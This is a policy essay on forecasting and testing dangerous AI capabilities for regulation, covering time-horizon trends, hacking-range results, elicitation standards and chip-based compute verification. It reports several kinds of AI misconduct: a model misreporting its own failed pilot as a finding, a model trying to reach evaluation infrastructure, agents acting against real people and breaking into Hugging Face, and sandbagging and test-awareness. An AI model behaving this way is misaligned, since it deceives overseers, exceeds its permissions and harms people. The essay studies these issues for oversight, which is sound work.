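Training a family of small models for every forecast is expensive, and outsiders can't do it when a company keeps its methods secret. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues instead used models that other people had already trained. They combined each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, using the weights that best summarize the scores. This number accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in scores. Within a family of models built by similar methods, it rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and an S-shaped curve converts it into a predicted score on the task of interest.

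The method works best for a developer scaling up a training recipe it has already used. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) points out that a new model family needs testing before anyone can place it on the curve. A forecast from an old family's compute also leaves out improvements in algorithms, so it tends to be too low.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Some predicted the score directly from compute or release date, and others used compute or release date to predict a model's general ability, then predicted the score from that. They measured general ability with either a summary score like Ruan's or a rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and repeatedly used the earlier groups to predict the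 scores of the best models in the next one. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Chatbot Arena ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the summary score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods didn't use compute. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because the researchers counted only pre-training compute and had few leading models on which to measure the errors. Release date also forecasts the capability of the best model available by a given month, so it can't help a regulator judge which of two training runs planned for the same month is more dangerous.

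The team then forecast that in January 2026 agents would score 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in a simple set-up and 87 percent in the best one. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast for the best set-up. The forecast for a simple set-up was much too low, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2 percent that September with only a command line and a file editor, although it could reason for much longer than the models in the study.

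Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the gains from extra inference and might be too conservative. They forecast scores of 55 and 66 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Anthropic reported 76.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5, but the model had ten attempts at each challenge, so the comparison is rough.

The set-up in which a model was tested changed its score by more than the forecasting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench problems in the researchers' simple set-up and 62 percent in the best public one. A forecast is therefore of little use to a regulator unless it specifies the assumed tools and effort.

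### Extrapolating time horizons

For long, autonomous tasks, the usual method is to extend the trend in METR's time horizons, the length of human task that a model completes half the time. If the horizon is h today and doubles every d days, then after t days it will be:

h x 2^(t/d)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the doubling time at about seven months in March 2025. METR's more recent fit, for models since 2023, gives about 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert. Suppose that the best model today has a horizon of 12 hours and a developer plans to finish its successor in 270 days:

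| Doubling time | Forecast horizon after 270 days |
|---|---|
| Seven months (2025 estimate) | 29 hours |
| 158 days | 39 hours |
| 129 days | 51 hours |
| 104 days | 73 hours |

A range of 39 to 73 hours would be good enough for most planning. But it depends on the starting figure being right and the trend continuing.

The starting figure depends on how quickly METR's human experts worked. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would widen the forecast in the table to between 17 and 167 hours. At the current doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months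 of progress. The reanalysis also couldn't rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time as well.

Fithian's statistical study gives some support to extrapolating from today's leading models. The range of task lengths that models progress through unusually easily ends at tasks that take humans about 30 minutes. Beyond that, difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumes. Today's leading models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so the easy range should distort forecasts about them less than it distorts the historical trend.

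The trend could change. METR found that steady doubling fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve. It also saw no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. But AI now does part of the research, which could speed up progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. If horizons began to double twice as fast as in the central forecast, the forecast of 51 hours would rise to about 220.

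Such forecasts can fail quickly. In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous leader. By early March, 24 hours no longer looked plausible to Cotra, whose new guess was more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks of about a work week, which is already near the top of the January range.

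Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either. Its 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is about 15 months of progress at the current doubling time. In this case, METR's estimate for a model it had already tested was less precise than the trend's error range suggests a forecast for a model a year away should be. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

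Forecasts can also overstate what models can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real research being much messier than a benchmark. The gap is a good reason to doubt that a model with a 50-hour horizon can do a researcher's job for a week. It is less reassuring about hacking, because a break-in has a clear end point, as METR's tasks do.

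### Smaller models and unfinished ones

A developer can also look for the dangerous ability in a smaller version of the planned model. OpenAI used a similar method for an ordinary ability when it predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But trends in smaller models don't always continue. On one test of judgment in the GPT-4 technical report, larger models had done progressively worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

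If the small model shows no ability at all, there is no curve to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine, 2024) addresses this problem by fine-tuning small models on the task, which makes the ability appear at a lower level of compute. The researchers measured how that level changed with the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. For a planned run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need a comparable model trained with at least 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP, which is already expensive. Using the method to forecast weapons capabilities would also mean deliberately training a model to be dangerous, so the developer would need security in place before the experiment.

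The shortest-range forecast is based on tests of the model itself part-way through training. If a developer tested at every doubling of compute, as OpenAI's first framework required, the tests in a 120-day run at constant speed would fall on days 15, 30, 60 and 120. There would be no test between days 60 and 120, which is half the run. A regulator could add a test three quarters of the way through, or schedule tests by days as well as by compute.

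A full METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. If training continues while evaluators spend two weeks testing the model from day 60, the results will apply to a model trained with about a fifth less compute than the developer's latest version. Stopping training would leave the chips idle, which would cost about $8 million over two weeks if a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated. It makes more sense to continue training during routine tests and stop only if a quick automated check finds something alarming.

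A half-trained model can also look safer than it is, because it hasn't yet had the reinforcement learning that makes it a good agent. Evaluators could give a copy a short round of that training before testing it. They should also test during the reinforcement learning itself, when ability can rise very fast, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

### Provisional duties

An inaccurate forecast can still be useful to a regulator if the duties that depend on it are provisional. Before training, the developer would estimate the model's abilities as a range. The upper end would determine the precautions that apply from the first day, and test results would later confirm or remove them. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill took a similar approach but used training compute instead of a forecast.

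How cautious to be depends on what each error costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra security for a training run costs $30 million. If the model is dangerous, there is a 2 percent chance that someone steals it before the test is finished and the developer has reacted, and the theft would do $50 billion of damage. If the security would prevent the theft and p is the probability that the model is dangerous, buying it early is worthwhile when:

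p x 0.02 x $50 billion > $30 million

That holds whenever p is above 3 percent, so the developer could reasonably wait only if it were at least 97 percent sure that the model was harmless.

None of these forecasting methods can give that assurance about a model at the frontier. If a regulator considered a 40-hour hacking horizon dangerous, a forecast of 17 to 167 hours would not settle whether the model will be dangerous, and it would be sensible to prepare as if it will be. A company a year or two behind the frontier has better evidence, because other developers have already trained comparable models and evaluators have tested them. If those models were harmless and the company is using ordinary methods, it could start with lighter duties.

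A forecast that is too high wastes the $30 million and perhaps delays the model. A small developer might give up on training it. If the forecast is too low, the weights are poorly protected, and nobody can take back a stolen copy. The developer may also have a $70 million model that it can't release until its staff build safeguards they could have started months earlier.

The developer would write the forecast and usually save money by making it low. A regulator could compare each company's past forecasts with its test results and add a margin to the next forecast. If a company's last three models had twice the predicted horizon, the regulator would double the next prediction. The margin would also correct honest mistakes, which matters because Cotra had no stake in a low number and was still far off.

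### Waiting periods

A developer can start using a model for its own research as soon as training ends, when testing has barely begun. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people understanding or intervening.

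As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for each model that "advances the frontier". Fourteen days is just about enough for one METR evaluation if nothing goes wrong, and leaves no time to act on the results. Sixty to 90 days would give evaluators time to repeat a doubtful test and the company time to respond.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much the wait would slow AI down, under the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

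By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued during the delay. That does little to slow AI down, but Anthropic's main purposes were security and alignment, and it gained the full six weeks for those.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks the risk can become very small only after years of slowdown, probably with Chinese agreement, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, whereas Lifland sees more promise in limiting the compute companies spend on AI research.

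An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months before. At the current doubling time, the newest model they could use for research would have about a quarter of the time horizon of the best model in existence. With a 60- to 90-day wait, it would have between 60 and 70 percent of the best model's time horizon.

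The nine-month rule depends only on the date training finished, so it requires no forecast or capability test. Under Amodei's rule, someone must decide whether a model is significantly more capable than the last one, and a company in a hurry has a reason to understate a large advance. A regulator could avoid that dispute by applying the wait to every new model above the compute threshold and ending it early for those that a quick test shows are weak.

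Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't wait too. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that bound all of them would remove most of that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

### Which duties can wait for the test

A duty can wait for the capability test result if the developer loses nothing by the delay. Filters against misuse by customers can wait, for example, because customers can't misuse a model before they have access to it. Security for the weights has to start with the training run, because the weights and training infrastructure are targets from the first day. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's June framework, describes both as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states.

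| Duty | When it has to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security for weights and training systems | Before training | A thief can copy an unfinished model and continue its training |
| A secure test environment | Before the first test of an agent | The test itself can cause harm, as in the attack on Hugging Face |
| Limits on internal use | When training ends, or earlier if staff use unfinished versions | The developer can put the model to work at once |
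| Building safeguards and hiring staff | During training, if the forecast is worrying | The work takes months, but the developer can stop if the test is reassuring |
| Filters and checks on customers | After the test, before release | Outsiders have no access yet |
| Lasting audits and limits on who may use the model | After the test | They are costly, and only a dangerous model needs them |

Security is the hardest of these duties to impose on a small developer, because it costs the most before anyone knows whether the model needs it. But if the weights leaked during training, regulators could no longer keep the model from other people, even if a test later showed it was dangerous. The developer could train on a cloud provider's secured systems instead of building its own, and ask the regulator to lift the requirement as soon as the finished model passes its test.

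## Whether capability tests can carry legal weight

Lifting a duty after a test detects no dangerous ability makes sense only if the test would have detected that ability had it been there. An agent that breaks into a test network has proved that it can do so with the tools it had, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it too little time, poor tools or unclear instructions.

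### What a failed attempt proves

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, evaluators who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures.

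If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of n failures in a row = (1 - p)^n

A hypothetical model with a 10 percent success rate would fail 12 attempts in a row 28 percent of the time. An attacker who could use that model to make 20 attempts on a target that didn't react would still have an 88 percent chance of getting in.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the set-up is wrong. The AI Security Institute once made a hacking test unsolvable by misconfiguring it. AI evaluators can make similar mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes asking GPT-6 Astra to carry out a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Regulators who hope that AI will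 make testing cheap would have to catch errors like this.

Positive results need checking too, because a model can pass a test by cheating. In the institute's impossible test, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation infrastructure. A success is still easier to check than a failure, because the evaluator can read the record of that run instead of having to think of everything the testers could have tried and didn't.

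Weaknesses in a capability test matter little if its results can only add duties, as under the FRONTIER Act. They matter a great deal if a negative result removes duties, because every weakness then helps the developer. Without falsifying anything, the developer can get a negative result by not trying very hard to elicit the model's capabilities.

How much a negative result should reassure a regulator also depends on what the regulator believed before the test. In the earlier invented example comparing regimes, 7 of the 25 models above 10^25 FLOP were dangerous, and the test caught 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless ones. A model that the test cleared would still have about a 4 percent chance of being dangerous. If a regulator instead thought a leading company's next model was 80 percent likely to be dangerous, because the last one nearly was, the same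 negative result would still leave about a 30 percent chance.

### Two models and a hardened network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports a much clearer result. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated network and represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute planted a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but not into this one.

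*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a task in which each model started with access to the network but no login credentials, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
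| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. A standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security patches. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says that the models effectively began with a foothold, and that the institute will test attacks with and without one separately in the next version.

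The institute also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but it means the result doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version.

The models had no internet access or human help, which made the task harder than necessary. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes that better scaffolding or a bigger budget might have improved them.

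The finding bears directly on OpenAI's own rating of the models. Under the company's framework, a model can reach the Critical level for hacking in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tested the second. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute considers the result support for the Critical rating. A sceptic could reply that a network without defenders isn't fully hardened, and that the test gives little evidence about the first route.

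Before it had this evidence, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level and had therefore stepped up its testing of safeguards and security. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* at the start of September that the company considered the model to have reached that level. Acting when a dangerous ability can't be ruled out is sensible because negative test results are weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

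GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy may be the most useful result for a legislator. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. More importantly, Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face's real systems in July. It worked alongside a more capable model, so the attack doesn't show what Sol could have done alone. But a law that exempted every model that failed Zero Energy would have exempted one that had already taken part in a real attack.

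### Models that suspect a test

The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Alignment evaluations test behaviour, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suspecting a test is weaker than believing one is under way, and a model might have the same suspicion in ordinary use and behave just as well there, but evaluators can't assume that it will.

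Capability tests are less vulnerable than behavioral tests to a model detecting that it is being tested. A model that lacks the skill to break into a network can't do so even if it detects the test, so success still shows that it has the skill. Failure is less reliable evidence when the model detects the test, but only if it has an incentive to underperform.

Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. This is reassuring because the institute had by then studied more than 30 advanced systems. But the finding is about a year old, a long time in this field, and it doesn't cover a developer who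 wants its model to score badly.

Evaluators are still working on ways to detect sandbagging. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published an exercise that compared ten detection methods. Legislators shouldn't assume that a method that worked on 2025 models will work on later ones, or treat good behaviour in a test as proof that a model is trustworthy. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence that a model is untrustworthy, especially if the model had identified the situation as a likely test.

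### Tests that every new model passes

A test is saturated when the leading models all score at or near the maximum. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. OpenAI says these scores reach the limit of what the tests can measure.

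Hacking simulations are also becoming too easy for models. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time anyone used it. A model had first completed the much weaker network only in April.

A regulator can still impose duties at a fixed danger level after a test saturates. If breaking into Zero Energy is dangerous enough to require safeguards, it stays dangerous when ten models can do it. But the regulator can't use the test to impose stricter duties on the most capable of those ten models, because the test no longer distinguishes them.

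A test becomes more useful for exempting weak models once it is saturated, meaning that every leading model passes it. A new model that repeatedly fails such a test, even with good tools, is probably well behind the leading models. With automatic scoring, it would take little effort to exempt the harmless models that a low compute threshold catches.

Some tests are still hard enough to separate the leading models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports results on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent, but neither solved any in the top tier. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, even though it solved some of Irregular's hard challenges.

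### Test tasks and real work

A model that does well on tests can still do poor work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

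That finding makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because tasks leave the set once models master them. Hong and colleagues had already dropped the task of making a basic chart because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgment. Work that scores 65 percent also counts as a failed task, since a manager would send it back.

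Epoch's results are a good reason not to base a duty about automated research on benchmark scores, but they matter much less for hacking, because a clumsy break-in still succeeds. Biological weapons probably fall somewhere in between, because a model can give correct written answers that a novice can't use in a laboratory.

Even a simulated hacking test leaves things out. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre, warns that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily find and fix real vulnerabilities. In response, the British government held weekly sessions in which staff used leading models to scan its own public code.

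Benchmarks may also be badly made. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four. A law that relies on a benchmark should at least require the benchmark's makers to publish enough detail for such a review, or to give it to the regulator.

### Who pays, and who chooses

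Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price would cost about $2,000, which is trivial for a developer that spent tens of millions on training. Building a good test is the expensive part, and because tests saturate quickly, someone has to keep building new ones.

Dangerous tests also need expensive security. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most evaluation work only at the end of September (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If a law had required the institute's result before every release, the pause would have either delayed developers or forced the regulator to allow the release of untested models.

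Better security can also make a test less realistic. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and one of its first changes was to restrict it. If a model then fails the test, the reason may be that it lacked internet access.

A testing company that is paid by the developer and wants another contract has little reason to spend an extra week trying to make the model succeed. Stopping early is hard to punish because it looks like thrift rather than fraud. Licensing may discourage the worst testers, but the law also has to specify how much effort is enough.

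### Making a negative result worth more

An elicitation standard would set that minimum effort. It could require evaluators to:

- switch off safeguards, so that a refusal doesn't look like inability;
- use the best tools and scaffolding available, and fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks;
- raise the time and token budget until more of it stops helping;
- run each task a fixed number of times and report every run;
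- show that a stronger model or a skilled person can complete the task in the same set-up.

The last requirement would have revealed that the institute's test was impossible. It also makes Sol's failure on Zero Energy more informative, because the Astra models' results showed that the network could be beaten.

A standard can't guarantee that evaluators found the best method, and it will go out of date as tools improve. But it gives a regulator something definite to check, and a developer can no longer get a negative result simply by testing the model badly.

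Using several testers helps if the law treats one positive result as enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose each of three testers has a 10 percent chance of missing such an ability, and their mistakes are independent. All three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if the developer can hire all three and submit only the most favourable report, it will have a negative result to submit 27 percent of the time. The law should therefore require developers to register each test before it starts and hand over every result. In practice testers share tools and assumptions, so the benefit of using several will be smaller than in this calculation.

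Evaluators can also keep tasks secret so that developers can't train on them. This protects against high scores from memorized answers and makes it harder for a developer to teach a model to fail a particular test. But a task becomes less secret each time somebody uses it, which makes this approach expensive to maintain.

Incident reports can correct tests that understated what a model can do. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of what OpenAI's models could do together than a dozen failed simulations would have been. An absence of incidents is weaker evidence. It provides some information about a model that millions of people have used for a year, but almost none about an unreleased one.

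A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. The developer of a weak model could argue that the model fails tests that older models pass, that the evaluators met the elicitation standard, and that comparable models have been in use for a year without serious harm. Each argument covers some of the gaps in the others. The developer of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra can't argue that the model is too weak to cause serious harm, so its case has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get round its hacking safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model didn't refuse the other 8.5 percent, the developer would also need to show that monitoring catches the people who get through.

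One weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes them and knows much more about the model than the reader does, so a well-written argument can hide a bad assumption. A safety case is still better than a bare score, because an outsider can challenge each step of the argument separately.

### Matching the duty to the result

A test result can support some duties much better than others:

| Result | What it can justify | What it can't justify alone |
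|---|---|---|
| The model completes a realistic dangerous task | Strong security, safeguards and checks on who gets access | An emergency order that depends on an imminent attack |
| A model well behind the frontier fails under a good elicitation standard | Lifting the costly duties until the next scheduled test | A permanent exemption |
| A leading model fails under the same standard | A later deadline for some safeguards, with frequent retesting | Lifting security or limits on internal use |
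| The model behaves badly in an alignment test | Delaying release while the developer investigates | A conclusion about what the model is able to do |
| The model behaves well in an alignment test | Very little | Lifting any duty |

A developer that must renew its exemption every six months has a reason to keep up with improvements in scaffolding, while one with a permanent exemption has a reason to avoid learning about them.

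Under these rules, a weak model that crosses a compute threshold could be exempted from the expensive requirements after a few weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the leading models when OpenAI released it in July, so failing on Zero Energy would not have exempted it. Its failures would have given OpenAI at most some extra time to build safeguards.

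## What outsiders can check

In a two-stage regime, the developer supplies most of the evidence. It reports its own training compute and decides which copy of a model evaluators get and for how long. A regulator or auditor who doesn't trust the developer needs a way to check both, and so does a rival state that has signed an agreement.

### The trail that chips leave

Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

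Finding the chips is harder than finding their owners. Epoch has located the data centres that house 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Large sites are recognisable in satellite images because they need rows of cooling towers, which few other buildings of their size have. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, while a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

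Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is hiding it. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and 10^26 in about four months. Purchase records and satellites can therefore limit how much secret training is possible, but they can't confirm that nobody has crossed a threshold.

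Cloud records give more detail about a particular run, because the provider bills for chip-hours. Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires knowing how busy the chips were. If a customer rented H100s for 60 million chip-hours, the run would have used 6.5 x 10^25 FLOP at 30 percent of full speed and 1.1 x 10^26 at 50 percent, so the bill alone isn't enough to determine whether it exceeded the American threshold. A developer that trains in its own data centres has no outside supplier to confirm the hours.

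### Shavit's inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed taking the evidence from the chips themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) The scheme has four steps:

1. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, copies the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments. It also records a hash of each copy, a short code that in practice only that exact data would produce.
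2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners, check them for tampering and read the hashes. The developer must produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. Inspectors check that the transcript would really have produced those weights, and then work out from it how much compute the run used.

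Random inspections work because a large run involves many chips. If a share q of a company's chips holds evidence of an illegal run, and inspectors examine n chips, then:

chance of missing the run = (1 - q)^n

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,000 of them for a month, enough for about 10^25 FLOP at full speed. At the copying rate Shavit assumes, about 95 percent of those chips would hold a copy of the weights, so q is 0.038. Inspecting 60 chips would catch the company about 90 percent of the time.

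Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. This assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector each year. The workload rises as the threshold falls, so scaling Shavit's figure gives:

| Threshold | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
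|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 23,000 | 23 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 232,000 | 232 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 million | 2,320 |

With today's 20 million chips, these numbers would double if the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed. The 90 percent chance of detection applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, because a copy of the weights saved before a run crosses the threshold isn't evidence of a violation.

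The fourth step is the least developed. Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, training isn't perfectly reproducible, and developers don't want to show inspectors their data. Older chips may lack the security features that the firmware needs. Inspectors would also need to tell model training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Shavit had no reliable way to do this.

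One advantage of the scheme is that inspectors could use the transcript to find a finished model that the developer hadn't declared, and then test what it can do.

### Where the methods stand now

Three years later, two of the mechanisms a treaty would need most, on-chip meters and proofs of training, are still in research and development, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviews 20 mechanisms. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that existing chips supply little usage data that an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced owner can modify the chips.

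Some researchers have therefore tried measuring chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. A statistical model fitted only to idling and inference, the permitted work, flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training. This held for all five disguises Kimpson tried. When training alternated with permitted work, the model detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

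The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips monitored separately would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to respond only to patterns across many chips. A more serious weakness is that the operator could secretly train a model during the initial recording, when the monitor learns what permitted work looks like. The monitor can then miss later training without giving any sign of a fault. The method detects training, which is enough to enforce a ban, but it doesn't measure the total FLOP used.

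Inspectors could also monitor the data passing through a cluster's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record everything entering and leaving a cluster of chips, so that inspectors could later compare the traffic with the declared work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds random challenges, in which the operator must show that a permitted computation would have produced a given output. If permitted computations can explain nearly all the output, little room remains for sending out the results of a secret run. Neither method works on a cluster that inspectors don't know about.

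*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the verification tools aren't ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

### Publishing how a company uses its compute

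Dean and Larsen's proposal for limiting the share of compute that goes into improving models doesn't depend on new chips. A company would log every job it runs, with the chip-hours used, the person or program responsible, the model involved and whether the output feeds into training. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

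Dean and Larsen admit that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If this means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities work, the cap they consider, could really be using 21 percent. That is still about two thirds less than the 64 percent that capabilities research takes in their example of a company without a cap.

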